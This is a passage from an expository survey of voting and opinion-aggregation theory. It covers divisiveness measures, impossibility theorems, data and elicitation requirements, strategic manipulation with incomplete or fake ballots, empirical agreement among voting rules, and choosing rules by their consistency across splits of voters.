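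In *Selecting the Most Conflicting Pair of Candidates*, Delemazure, Janeczko and colleagues (2024) instead look for two issues that set voters against each other. For each pair, they add up the number of places between the two issues on the ballots that rank the first issue higher, then do the same for the ballots that rank the second higher. One of their rules, MaxNash, picks the pair with the largest product of the two sums. Another, MaxSwap, picks the pair whose smaller sum is largest. The smaller sum is the number of neighbouring swaps needed to make all voters agree about the pair.

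| Pair | Places apart, voters who prefer the first | Places apart, the others | Product | Smaller sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 8 | 10 | 80 | 8 |
| a and c | 7 | 8 | 56 | 7 |
| b and c | 6 | 5 | 30 | 5 |

For the eleven voters, both rules pick a and b. They can differ when one pair divides people more evenly and another divides them more deeply. Delemazure and colleagues tried their rules on a poll from the 2017 French presidential election, using 5,755 people who ranked all eleven candidates, weighted to match the official vote. MaxSwap chose the far-left and far-right candidates. MaxNash chose the Socialist and the far-right candidate. Delemazure and colleagues suggest that MaxNash favours better-known candidates, about whom voters have strong preferences, even if they divide voters less evenly. The two candidates with the highest Borda scores were from the left and the liberal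 centre.

No rule for selecting a pair of issues can meet all three conditions that Delemazure and colleagues would like. A selected pair should stay selected when voters place its two members further apart. The rule should choose only pairs that voters disagree about, if any exist. It should also never choose a pair when the ballots can be matched so that another pair is at least as far apart on every ballot and further apart on one. Suppose two voters hold abcd and badc. They disagree only about a and b and about c and d, so the rule must pick one of these pairs. If it picks a and b, and the second voter then moves a to the bottom, giving bdca, a and b are further apart and should stay selected. But moving a away from b also moves it past c and d, so the voters now disagree about a and d as well. Those two are 3 places apart on one ballot and 2 on the other, against 3 and 1 for a and b,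 so the rule can't choose a and b. Starting with c and d fails in a similar way.

### Conditions designed for divisiveness

If arguments about winners don't justify a measure of divisiveness, we need arguments about divisiveness itself. Endriss keeps anonymity and neutrality, which are as reasonable here as they are in voting, and proposes several new axioms for functions that select the most divisive issues. Five of them matter most:

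- **Position unanimity:** an issue that everyone puts in the same place is not among the most divisive, unless all the voters hold the same ranking.
- **Uniform reinforcement:** adding new voters who hold every possible ranking equally often doesn't change which issues are most divisive.
- **Clone consistency:** if two issues are among the most divisive and are not clones of each other, then every clone of either one (any issue next to it on every ballot) is too.
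- **Inversion invariance:** turning every ballot upside down doesn't change the result.
- **Pareto efficiency:** an issue that everyone ranks below some other issue is never selected.

Borda divisiveness satisfies position unanimity, since it is 0 for any issue that every voter ranks in the same position. If the voters don't all hold the same ranking, some other issue has a positive rank variance and therefore a positive divisiveness. But divisiveness based on the square of the Borda score also satisfies this axiom, so we can't use it to choose between the two.

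Inversion invariance can help justify a divisiveness measure built on the Borda score. When we reverse the ballots of the four voters from the first example, c and d take over the top two places and a and b the bottom two. The squared score selects a and b before the reversal and c and d after it, while the ordinary Borda score selects all four both times. The squared score therefore fails the test, as does the vector (3, 2, 1, e), because a four-issue vector passes only if the gap between first and second place equals the gap between third and last. Someone who thinks that strong support and strong opposition contribute equally to division therefore has a reason to use Borda that doesn't depend on its merits as a voting rule. The reason is incomplete, because (4, 3, 1, 0) also passes.

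Ordinary reinforcement, the axiom most important to the case for scoring rules, is wrong for divisiveness, because two groups can each agree internally about an issue while holding opposite views of it. Suppose one pair of voters ranks three issues abc and acb, and another pair ranks them bca and cba. Within each pair, both voters agree about a, so b and c are the most divisive issues. Reinforcement would require the same result for all four voters together. But two of the four put a first and the other two put it last, so a is now the most divisive issue. Endriss makes the same point with twelve voters and four issues.

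Uniform reinforcement is meant to keep the acceptable part of that axiom. The new voters' opinions have no pattern, and Endriss argues that they affect every issue the same way. But he proves that rank variance fails the condition. His main example has five issues, but three are enough. A three-issue example starts with two voters, who hold abc and bac, and adds one voter for each of the six possible rankings.

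| Issue | Rank variance, two voters | Rank variance, eight voters | Borda divisiveness, two voters | Borda divisiveness, eight voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| c | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.73 |

Under rank variance, c goes from the least divisive issue to the most divisive. Endriss considers this a clear reason to reject rank variance. But the last two columns show that Borda divisiveness fails on the same ballots. Those columns ignore group size, but weighting by group size doesn't help, since c is still the most divisive issue for every value of α from 0 to 1. Anyone who rejects rank variance on these grounds must also reject Borda divisiveness.

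It may be better to question the uniform reinforcement axiom. The original voters both put c last, but some of the newcomers put it first. In the enlarged group, c is first on two ballots, second on two and last on four, while a is first on three, second on three and last on two. It seems fair to call c the more divisive issue. The method of moving issues to the top does satisfy uniform reinforcement if it uses average swap distance, because it then depends only on pairwise counts. The newcomers split every pair evenly, which leaves each majority's lead unchanged. But that dependence on pairwise counts is also why the method rated b as divisive as a and c when one voter ranked the issues abc and the other cba.

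### Three impossibility theorems

Endriss proves that some of these axioms are incompatible. For example, with three or more issues, no function satisfies anonymity, neutrality, position unanimity and clone consistency. The proof uses only two voters, one ranking the issues abc and the other cba.

1. If we exchange the names of a and c, we get the same two ballots, held by the other voter in each case. By anonymity and neutrality, a and c are therefore either both selected or both left out.
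2. Both voters put b second, so position unanimity excludes b.
3. The function must select something, so it selects a and c.
4. Issues a and b are next to each other on both ballots, which makes them clones, while a and c are not. Since a and c are both selected, clone consistency requires b to be selected as well, which contradicts step 2.

Another theorem shows that the method of moving issues to the top can't satisfy position unanimity if the index treats all issues alike. Moving an issue to the top of every ballot gives the same profile, apart from the names, as moving its clone there, so the method always selects both clones or neither. With the ballots abc and cba, b is a clone of both a and c, so all three must be selected, including b, which both ballots rank second.

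The remaining theorem is that Pareto efficiency conflicts with position unanimity. Suppose the voters' rankings are abc and acb. Everyone ranks b and c below a, so Pareto efficiency allows only a. But everyone puts a first, so position unanimity excludes a. A weaker version of position unanimity, which makes an exception when the function selects every issue, doesn't remove the conflict because Pareto efficiency excludes b and c.

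### Which condition to give up

Pareto efficiency seems the easiest to drop. It suits a group that must choose one proposal and wants to know which serious contender needs more debate, since there is little point in debating a proposal that everyone likes less than another. In a general account of public opinion, though, it would hide real divisions over unpopular proposals. It also conflicts with inversion invariance. If a single voter ranks a above b, Pareto efficiency selects a, and if we reverse the ballot, it selects b, but inversion invariance requires the same answer both times.

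A group that wants Pareto efficiency could instead let the function select no issues. Endriss requires it to select at least one, but when the voters' rankings are abc and acb, the natural answer is that no serious contender is divisive. Allowing an empty selection wouldn't help with the clone theorem, because the ballots abc and cba are completely opposed, and a function that found nothing divisive there would be useless.

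Position unanimity is harder to give up, since it seems wrong for a measure to label a proposal divisive when everyone ranks it in the same place. But suppose the ballots are abc and cba, so both voters rank b second. A vote between a and b splits them as evenly as a vote between a and c, so someone who expects the group to decide between two proposals at a time could accept that b is as divisive as the others. The same disagreement between positions and pairs arises in choosing winners, and someone who prefers pairwise counts there may well prefer them here.

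If we want to measure how far apart people place an issue, clone consistency is the condition to give up, at least in this form. Endriss himself suggests that his version may be too narrow a way to express the idea that similar proposals deserve similar treatment. Its definition of similarity is also very broad. Suppose two camps rank 101 issues in opposite orders. Each issue is then a clone of its neighbours, so if the issues at the two ends are among the most divisive, the axiom requires their neighbours to be as well, then the next ones, and so on to the middle issue, which everyone ranks in the same place.

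The problem the axiom was meant to address remains, however. Suppose two voters rank three issues abc and cba, so that a and c both have a Borda divisiveness of 1. Someone then submits a near-copy of a, and both voters place it directly below a. The divisiveness of a falls to 0.44, partly because both voters prefer a to its copy, so that comparison adds a 0 to the average. The copy also scores 0.44, and c is now the only issue selected. A milder axiom might require that when one of the most divisive issues gains a clone, either the issue or its clone stays among the most divisive. The proof with abc and cba doesn't rule out this milder axiom, but Borda divisiveness fails it.

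## How much data do these measures need, and how easily are they distorted?

On a platform with a hundred proposals, hardly anyone ranks them all, so the operators have to decide which questions to ask and how to handle missing answers. Some measures need much more information than others.

### What pairs leave out

Ouaguenouni and colleagues organise this information in a *plurality matrix*. It has a row for every subset of two or more issues, and each row gives the share of voters who rank each issue first within that subset. The matrix for the eleven voters is shown below.

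| Subset | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 5/11 | 6/11 | |
| a, c | 5/11 | | 6/11 |
| b, c | | 6/11 | 5/11 |
| a, b, c | 5/11 | 4/11 | 2/11 |

A measure has *level* k if we can calculate it from the rows for subsets of up to k issues, but not from smaller subsets alone. The Borda score and the agreement index have level 2, because they use only pairwise counts. Rank variance and Borda divisiveness have level 3.

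The variance depends on the square of the number of issues that a voter ranks below a. Squaring that number produces a term for each two rivals b and c, which equals 1 if the voter prefers a to both. Let p(ab) be the share of voters who prefer a to b, and p(abc) the share who rank a first among a, b and c. Then

variance of a = the sum of p(ab)·(1 − p(ab)) over all rivals b + the sum of p(abc) − p(ab)·p(ac) over all ordered pairs of rivals b and c

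In the running profile, the first sum for issue b is 2 × 30/121, and the second is 2 × (4/11 − 36/121), or 16/121. They add up to 76/121, or 0.628. Similarly, divisiveness needs triples because a's score among the voters who prefer a to b depends on how many of them also prefer a to c.

Suppose again that one acb voter switches to abc and one bca voter to cba. Every pairwise count stays the same, and so do the Borda scores and the agreement index. But b loses a first place and c gains one, so the divisiveness of b falls from 0.633 to 0.45 and that of c rises from 0.367 to 0.55. The two issues trade places in the divisiveness order, and a platform that stored only pairwise counts could not detect this change.

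Ouaguenouni and colleagues compare four populations with 15 issues that differ in where voters rank one issue. Their comparison shows the same limits. The table gives the share of voters who rank that issue first in subsets of different sizes, along with the agreement index.

| Where voters put the issue | First of 2 | First of 3 | First of 5 | Agreement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half first, half last | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
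| 5% first, 95% last | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Equally often everywhere | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 19% first, 19% last, the rest in the middle | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0 |

The last two populations have the same shares for pairs and triples, so neither variance nor divisiveness can distinguish them. They first differ in subsets of five, and kurtosis can distinguish them because it has level 5. No fixed size is always enough, because for every k there are populations that match on all subsets of up to k issues and differ on larger ones.

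Plurality needs the most information. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, prove that even exact answers about every subset of m − 1 of the m issues aren't enough to determine which issue has the most first places. No method that uses only those answers can guarantee more than a one in m chance of identifying it. Their construction gives these eight ballots for four issues.

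| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 each | abcd, abdc, cdab, dcab |
| 2 each | cbad, dbac |

Issue a has two first places and b has none. Swapping a and b on every ballot reverses these counts but doesn't change the answer to any question about three issues.

Halpern and colleagues also work out which scoring rules we can calculate from subsets of t issues. In effect, the points must follow a polynomial of degree at most t − 1 in the position on the ballot. Pairs allow only a straight line, which gives the Borda rule. Triples also allow quadratics such as (3, 1, 0, 0). So a service that measures agreement by first places has to show each voter the whole list.

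### When pairs are enough

Pairs can be enough if opinions have a known structure. Preferences are *single-peaked* when the issues lie along a line and each voter likes an issue less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. If the line runs a, b, c, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c. The share who rank b first is therefore the share who prefer b to c minus the share who prefer a to b. For the eleven voters, this calculation gives b one first place instead of four, because three of them rank the issues acb, which doesn't fit the line. An analyst also has to know the order of the issues along the line, and in practice analysts rarely do.

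The other case is the *Plackett–Luce model*, which gives each issue a strength. A voter picks the issue to rank first with probability proportional to strength, then picks each later one from the remaining issues in the same way. Pairwise counts are enough to estimate the relative strengths, which determine the probability of every ranking. But the model assumes that all voters draw their rankings from the same distribution. In a polarised profile every pair splits evenly, so fitting the model would give equal strengths and predict a uniform profile, missing the camps that a divisiveness measure should find.

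### Short questions or long ones

Ouaguenouni and colleagues compare two ways to question voters. In a *chain*, a voter compares two issues, then compares the winner with a third, and so on. A chain of k issues takes k − 1 comparisons and reveals the voter's favourite among them. A full ranking of the k issues takes more effort but also reveals the favourite in every smaller subset. For example, a ranking of five issues reveals the favourite in each of the ten possible triples.

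Suppose there are ten issues, and we want a 95% chance that every share for triples is accurate to within five percentage points. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these requirements. (Its main text prints a different factor for rankings, which conflicts with the proof.)

| Task for each voter | Comparisons per voter | Voters | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three | 2 | 229,800 | 459,600 |
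| Ranking of five | 7 | 22,980 | 160,860 |
| Ranking of all ten | 22 | 1,915 | 42,130 |

Chains suit a platform with many casual visitors, while rankings suit a small group of patient ones. If we needed only pairwise shares, one comparison from each of about 74,000 voters would be enough.

These guarantees are cautious and cover every triple, and an average over many triples can be accurate with less data. For the 120 French proposals, the same guarantee would take about 970 million chains of three. No platform can measure each triple that well, so a platform's divisiveness values depend on errors averaging out across triples.

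Inferring comparisons that the voter never made in a chain can introduce a bias. Suppose half the voters hold acb and half hold bca, so that they split evenly between a and c. With chains of three in random order, we can always infer how an acb voter ranks a and c. For a bca voter, we can infer this only when a and c came up first, which happens a third of the time. If we count all the comparisons we can infer, c appears to win only a quarter of its contests with a.

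The calculations also assume that voters answer without error. When participants in the French experiment by Navarrete and colleagues sorted the same two proposals more than once, they gave the same order 79% of the time, compared with 89% in Brazil.

### Rankings with gaps

When voters leave some pairs uncompared, the Borda score has more than one natural replacement. Colley and colleagues calculate the share of comparisons an issue wins against each rival, then average these shares over all rivals to get its *win rate*. Navarrete and colleagues instead use a win percentage, which is the share of all its comparisons that an issue wins. The two measures can differ when some pairs are compared more often than others.

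For instance, suppose all eleven voters compare a with b and a with c, but only the two abc voters compare b with c.

| Issue | Full Borda score | Average of win shares | Pooled wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| b | 0.545 | 0.773 | 0.615 |
| c | 0.500 | 0.273 | 0.462 |

The average puts a above c because it gives two voters' opinions about b and c as much weight as eleven voters' opinions about another pair. Pooling avoids this, but it lowers the score of an issue that happens to be compared mostly with strong rivals. An issue that wins 30 of 90 comparisons with a favourite and 9 of 10 with an unpopular proposal has a pooled score of 39% and an average of 62%. A platform can avoid the problem by showing all pairs about equally often.

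Another approach is to fill in the missing positions, and *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) describes two ways to do it. If a voter ranks three of ten issues, we can give the other seven their average position, which is 7, or we can rescale the ranked positions to 0, 1/3 and 2/3 and give every unranked issue a 1. Both methods treat unranked issues as worse than ranked ones, which is reasonable if voters listed their favourites, but not if the platform chose which three to show. Filling in also affects measures of division, because an issue that many voters skipped will seem to have the same position on all their ballots.

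Kruger and Terzopoulou (2020), in *Strategic Manipulation with Incomplete Preferences*, score the comparisons directly. A ballot in their model is any set of comparisons without a cycle, and it doesn't have to be transitive. For example, someone might prefer a seaside hotel to a city hotel in summer, and the city hotel to a mountain one in winter, but have no view on seaside against mountain. They prove that scoring rules, where an issue's points depend on its place in the pattern of comparisons, are still the only rules that satisfy anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity. One such rule, *domination scoring*, gives an issue a point for each issue that the voter prefers it to, which is the same as Borda when rankings are complete.

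Incomplete ballots also let voters manipulate a result by omitting comparisons. In the running profile, the two cba voters want c to win, but burying b below a would elect a. Under domination scoring they can instead omit their comparison of b with a. This takes two points from b and gives none to a, so c wins with 11 points to 10 each for a and b. The same omission puts a first under averaged win shares, with 0.505 to c's 0.5, and makes all three issues tie under pooled wins.

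Kruger and Terzopoulou look for rules that prevent voters from lying by omitting, inventing or reversing a comparison. For each kind of lie there is a rule that prevents it, and one rule prevents both inventing and reversing. But any scoring rule that prevents omission as well as either of the others must give every issue the same score on every ballot. This is a problem for online platforms, where users can easily skip questions.

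### Missing comparisons

Colley and colleagues tested how missing data affects divisiveness. They generated complete rankings from 100 voters, deleted comparisons at random, and measured the correlation between the new and original divisiveness orders, averaging over 100 profiles for each setting. With α = 0, Borda scoring and more than about ten issues, deleting 10 to 20% of the comparisons brought the correlation below 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, the two orders disagree on a quarter of all pairs of issues.

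The share of comparisons needed to reach a correlation of 0.5 rose steeply with the number of issues.

| Issues | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 20% |
| 10 | about 70% |
| 18 | about 90% |

Borda and Copeland gave similar results. Purely random rankings needed more of the comparisons than rankings from the urn model, in which later voters often repeat an earlier ranking.

These populations don't look much like real ones. In the purely random profiles, the original order is mostly due to chance, so the incomplete data has little to recover. The urn profiles used for the main result contain about 23 different rankings on average, each unrelated to the rest, whereas real voters tend to share parts of their rankings. The experiment also used only 100 voters. If a much larger group lost the same share of comparisons, each split would still contain many people, and the order should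 change less where real differences exist.

Real data provide a better comparison between agreement and divisiveness. Navarrete and colleagues took random samples of the French responses and checked how closely the resulting orders matched those from the full data. The agreement order needed about 40,000 preferences to reach the same correlation that the divisiveness order reached with about 300,000. The larger figure exceeds the 217,034 comparisons used to calculate their published divisiveness values.

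They also removed one proposal at a time and counted how often the others kept their places, ignoring moves of up to four positions.

| Order | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 87.7% | 90.2% |
| Divisiveness | 33.9% | 60.9% |

The top proposal in each order never moved by more than four places, but most of the French divisiveness list depended on which other proposals were included. This makes sense because each of those proposals defines one of the splits, and sparse data make the gap for each split noisy.

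### Added and altered ballots

Deliberate interference is a realistic worry, since the platform that Navarrete and colleagues built came under cyberattack. A single voter can sometimes change which issue is most divisive. In an example from Colley and colleagues, four voters hold the rankings bcad, abcd, abcd and acbd, and the last voter changes the most divisive issue by submitting cadb instead.

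| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points, honest | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Borda points, altered | 9 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Divisiveness, honest | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Divisiveness, altered | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Issue b becomes the most divisive, while a remains the Borda winner. (Colley and colleagues print slightly different honest values for b and c, which don't follow from the definition.)

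In the running profile, by contrast, if one abc voter switches to cab, c replaces b as the Borda winner with 13 points to 11, but the divisiveness order is still a, b, c. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) defines the *margin of victory* as the smallest number of votes that must change to change the outcome, which is one in this profile.

Colley and colleagues studied a larger attack using a simple procedure that adds fake ballots. Each fake ballot copies the group's Borda ranking, except that the target issue alternates between first and last place from one ballot to the next. The attacker needs to know only the published agreement order. As the fake ballots accumulate, the target's divisiveness approaches 1.

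In purely random profiles with 100 voters and eight issues, adding about 35% more ballots made the least divisive issue the most divisive. Groups with more similar rankings were harder to manipulate. With Copeland scoring, the same change required about 10% more ballots in random profiles and about 50% more in the most correlated ones. A better manipulation procedure might need fewer. In the example with eleven voters, making c the most divisive issue takes 18 fake ballots, because a starts at the maximum divisiveness.

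The Borda winner is easier to change in the same kind of random profile. With 100 voters and eight issues, the lowest Borda total is on average about 70 points below the highest. Each fake ballot that puts the weakest issue first and the leader last closes the gap by 7 points. Roughly a dozen such ballots should be enough to make the weakest issue win, even though it must also overtake the issues in between. In the running profile, adding one cab ballot makes c the winner.

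Borda winners are much more robust to random errors. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) simulated elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters and randomly swapped candidates on the ballots. Borda winners tended to survive more swaps than plurality winners, and Borda winners who led by more than 50 points were very robust. But a 50-point lead offers little protection against an organised attack, because six extra ballots ranking the runner-up first and the leader last would reverse it.

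Random ballots don't favour any issue on average, so they tend not to change the Borda order. But they can change which issues look divisive, as the example with uniform reinforcement showed, because they add supporters and opponents to issues that everyone had ranked alike.

Divisiveness is easier to distort than Borda scores, and the difference is greatest when voters agree. If 100 voters all rank eight issues the same way, an attacker needs 15 extra ballots to replace the Borda winner with the runner-up. A single ballot that ranks the winner last lowers the winner's Borda score by only about 1%, but raises its divisiveness from 0 to 1 when α = 0.

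## How often do rules disagree in practice, and how can one choose between them?

Plurality, Borda and veto each give the eleven voters a different winner, but voting rules usually agree in real elections. *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) applied plurality, Borda, instant-runoff voting, Baldwin's method and Condorcet's method to the ballots from 521 single-winner elections, most of them for public office. All five rules gave the same winner in 85.4% of the elections, and 99% had a Condorcet winner.

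The table shows how often two rules chose the same winner. The figures for Condorcet's method leave out the few elections without a Condorcet winner.

| | Borda | Condorcet | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 89.4% | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| Borda | | 94.8% | 93.7% |
| Condorcet | | | 98.4% |

Other collections of ballots give similar results. Popov, Popova and Regenwetter (2014), in *Consensus in organizations*, compared seven rules on twelve presidential elections of the American Psychological Association, each with five candidates and between 13,000 and 20,000 voters. The rules agreed closely, especially about the best and worst candidates, and they still agreed when applied to small random samples of the ballots. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers about 4,000 elections and finds that instant-runoff voting and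 Condorcet methods nearly always elect the same candidate.

These figures probably overstate how often the rules would agree on complete rankings. In 430 of the elections that Calia and colleagues examined, 41.8% of voters ranked only one candidate. If every voter did so, all the rules would agree. Some contests also had an obvious winner, such as the 2020 Democratic primary in Hawaii, where Joe Biden's last rival withdrew before the voting ended. The 69 elections from trade unions and similar bodies were less one-sided, and the published percentages imply that all five rules agreed in only about 68% of them.

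### Close contests and incomplete ballots

Rules disagree most often when the leading candidates are close. Calia and colleagues found that Baldwin's method and instant-runoff voting chose different winners in 25 of 430 elections. All but a few of these were among the closest elections by Borda score. In the American Psychological Association's 2007 election, James Bray had the most first places and was the Condorcet winner, but a rival led him by 0.24% in Borda points, 39,518 to 39,424.

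The treatment of incomplete ballots also matters when a result is close. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, applied five versions of Borda to 421 American elections. Three versions differ only in the points they give when a voter leaves candidates out. The other two have larger gaps near the top of the ballot, such as 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 for six candidates. All five versions chose the same winner in 384 elections (91%). These last two and one of the first three share the points for missing places equally among the unranked candidates, and they agreed in nearly 96% of elections despite their different scoring vectors. The treatment of incomplete ballots therefore accounts for roughly half of the disagreements.

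One version of the Borda count gives unranked candidates no points but leaves the other points unchanged, and it can elect the wrong candidate even when there are only two. In a 2018 election in San Leandro, California, 11,902 voters put Aguilar first and 11,358 put Thomas first. More of Aguilar's supporters than Thomas's ranked a second choice, so under this version Thomas would have received more second-place points and won by 30,286 to 30,226.

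Rules sometimes disagree because they reward different things. Chamberlin, Coombs and Cohen (1984) studied five elections of the American Psychological Association in *An empirical study of some election systems*. In each election, they could place the rules' results along a single line, and a rule's position was closely related to the weight it gave to the variance of the candidates' rankings. Rank variance, which measures how much an issue divides people, therefore also helps explain why rules disagree about that issue.

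A 2022 election for the Alaska House of Representatives, which Fox and Bruyns analyse, fits this pattern. Sarah Vance had 52% of the first-place votes, but over 90% of the voters who preferred one of the two independents ranked Vance last or not at all. Two of the five versions of Borda elect the independent Louis Flora instead.

### Long lists and full rankings

There is less evidence about full rankings, but rules have many more opportunities to disagree on them. Suppose, for simplicity, that pairs of issues are independent and that two rules order any given pair the same way 99% of the time. Five issues form 10 pairs, so the two rankings match about 90% of the time. Twenty issues form 190 pairs, so the rankings match only about 15% of the time.

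*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2022 council election in Renfrewshire Ward 2, Scotland. Plurality, 2-approval, 3-approval, Borda and the single transferable vote (instant-runoff voting for several seats) all put Cathy McEwan first among the five candidates, but they differ on the lower places.

When an election fills several seats, differences between rules below first place can change who is elected. *A Comparison of Sequential Ranked-Choice Voting and Single Transferable Vote* (2023) applies both methods to 1,070 Scottish elections and finds different sets of winners in 485 of them (45.3%), although the two sets always overlap. Some of this difference is intentional, because the single transferable vote is designed to give minorities seats in proportion to their support.

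Opinion platforms may be harder cases than elections, since they often list dozens of proposals and have no parties to organise people's choices. According to *BallotRank* (2026), 536 of 538 American elections and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones had a Condorcet winner, but only 73.6% of 22,309 polls on an online voting service did. Some of those polls may have had few voters, which makes ties common. Rules that agree on which proposals are popular can still disagree on which are divisive, as the nearly uncorrelated divisiveness rankings from France and Brazil showed.

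### Choosing the most repeatable rule

Berker and colleagues propose *Aggregation by Consistency*, a method for choosing a rule by how repeatable its results are. Part of their motivation comes from peer review. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed about more than half of the accepted ones. Many people took this as a sign that the decisions were arbitrary. The method applies the same test to aggregation rules:

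1. Make a list of acceptable rules.
2. Toss a coin for each voter to split the voters into two groups.
3. Apply each rule to both groups, and count the pairs of issues that its two results order differently. A pair that is tied in either result counts as half.
4. Average over all possible splits, or in practice over a random sample of them, and keep the rule with the lowest average.

Without the penalty for ties, a rule that always declared a complete tie would be perfectly consistent. A rule that always returned the ranking abc would also be perfectly consistent, so every rule on the list must treat the issues alike.

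Berker and colleagues illustrate the method with equal numbers of voters who rank the issues abc, acb and bca. Suppose there are two of each, split into two groups. Under plurality, a has four first places, b has two and c has none, so c cannot come ahead of a or b in either group, and only the order of a and b can reverse. Under veto, each issue has two last places. If one group contains more of a's last places than b's, the other must contain fewer, so the two groups always produce opposite rankings, apart from ties.

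Averaged over all splits, the two results differ on 0.77 of 3 pairs under plurality and 2.44 under veto, so the method chooses plurality. The gap widens as the number of voters grows, with plurality's average approaching 0 and veto's approaching the maximum of 3. This is expected because the first places give some information about how the issues compare, while the last places are perfectly balanced.

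For the eleven voters, the averages are as follows.

| Rule | Ranking | Average disagreement between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | abc | 1.50 |
| Borda | bca | 2.35 |
| Veto | cba | 1.21 |

The method chooses veto, so c wins. Borda does worse than two unrelated rankings would on average, which is 1.5. Its totals of 12, 11 and 10 are nearly level, so an issue that leads in one half usually trails in the other. Veto has the largest spread of totals relative to the spread under unanimity, followed by plurality and then Borda, the same order as in the table.

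### What the method can and cannot satisfy

Since this method chooses rules instead of issues, it needs axioms of its own. Berker and colleagues prove that it satisfies *reversal symmetry*. If we turn every ballot upside down, the method replaces each scoring rule it had chosen with its mirror image, such as veto in place of plurality. (Borda is its own mirror image.)

Aggregation by Consistency also chooses plurality when only first places carry information. Suppose we copy every ballot many times and rearrange the places below first so that every order occurs equally often. If the list of scoring rules is finite and includes plurality, and no two issues have the same number of first places, the method chooses plurality once there are enough copies. A method that chooses rules by how satisfied voters are with the result can't single out plurality, because every scoring rule gives the same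 ranking for the whole group. Aggregation by Consistency can distinguish the rules because the lower places differ by chance between the two halves.

A version of reinforcement also applies to choosing rules. If a method chooses the same rule for two separate groups, it should choose that rule for the combined group. Aggregation by Consistency fails this condition, and Berker and colleagues prove that no method that treats voters alike can satisfy it along with the other two conditions. They consider this a small loss, because a rule that suits two groups separately may not suit them together if their opinions have different patterns.

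A more troubling failure is that moving an issue up on some ballots can lower it in the final ranking. This can happen even if no rule on the list has this failure, because the changed ballots can lead the method to choose a different rule. Again, no method that treats voters alike and satisfies reversal symmetry can prevent this. Berker and colleagues found that both failures were typically rare in experiments with simulated and real ballots.

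Other properties of the rules on the list also carry over to the method. For example, if every rule on the list elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so does the method.

We can try every rule on a short list if each is easy to compute, but searching all possible scoring vectors is much harder. Even for a single split into two equal groups, deciding whether any scoring vector gives both groups the same ranking is NP-complete. A fast general method for this problem would therefore also give a fast method for finding Kemeny rankings. Guaranteeing a result within a fixed factor of the minimum disagreement is also hard, because the method would have to find zero disagreement whenever zero is possible. Berker and colleagues use a random search, which worked well in their experiments but doesn't guarantee the best vector.

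### Telescopes, cities and racing drivers

Berker and colleagues first applied the method to reviewers' scores for 119 proposals to use a telescope. Each proposal had six to eight scores, which they split at random into two equal sets, leaving one out if the number was odd. They combined the scores in each set into a ranking of the proposals, in several ways, and compared the two rankings. The table gives the share of pairs that the rankings ordered differently, averaged over 1,000 splits.

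| Way of combining scores | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.364 |
| Geometric mean | 0.369 |
| Median | 0.371 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest scores | 0.371 |
| Maximum | 0.409 |
| Minimum | 0.444 |

The maximum and minimum do worst because each depends on a single reviewer. Even the mean reverses more than a third of the pairs, compared with half for two unrelated rankings. With only three or four scores on each side, the shortage of reviewers matters much more than the choice between the mean and the median.

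The second dataset comes from ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile whose applicants review one another's proposals. It covers two rounds, with 1,635 and 1,729 proposals. Each reviewer ranked ten proposals, and each proposal had ten reviewers. Borda, the best scoring vector that the search found, and a rule based on the Plackett–Luce model had similarly low disagreement. Plurality and veto did worse, as one would expect, because they use only one place on each ballot. ALMA's analysts had considered dropping each proposal's highest and lowest positions before applying Borda, but this made the results less consistent. Kemeny also did notably worse than Borda, though the search for a Kemeny ranking was limited to fifteen minutes per split and may not have found one.

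Berker and colleagues also used 25 American city elections from 2008 to 2012, with 4 to 25 candidates and between 2,477 and 262,312 voters. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave identical rankings for both halves in every split they tried, though the rule that did so varied between elections. Instant-runoff voting, which all the cities used, was the least consistent rule in some elections. Elections where no rule did well tended to have many candidates.

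In the Formula One data, the races are the voters and the drivers are the issues. The data cover 27 seasons between 1991 and 2018, with about 14 usable races in each. The official points became more consistent after the 2003 change and again after the 2010 change, and the recent vectors were more consistent than Borda or plurality. Berker and colleagues tested each official vector on the seasons that used it, so differences between the seasons could affect this comparison, but their separate tests within each period supported it. The search found a vector that was slightly more consistent still. That does not necessarily make it better for Formula One, since the organisers also want the title race to stay open.

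### Repeatable and wrong

A rule can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose a rule calculates Borda scores and then ranks the issue with the lowest score first. It treats all voters alike and all issues alike, and its rankings from two halves of the voters differ on exactly as many pairs as Borda's do. Consistency therefore gives no reason to prefer Borda to its opposite. Whoever chooses the rules to compare has to exclude absurd ones on other grounds.

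Consistency is also a poor guide when the group is large. With 11,000 voters in the same proportions as the eleven, the chance that two random halves give different rankings is less than one in a billion under plurality, Borda or veto. Yet plurality returns abc, Borda returns bca and veto returns cba. Splitting the voters tests how much a result depends on who happened to take part, which is a much smaller concern with a whole electorate than with ten reviewers.

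In small groups, the method tends to favour rules that produce large gaps. The eleven voters split 6 to 5 on every pair, so a near-tie arguably describes their opinions accurately, but Borda scores badly because it produces that near-tie.

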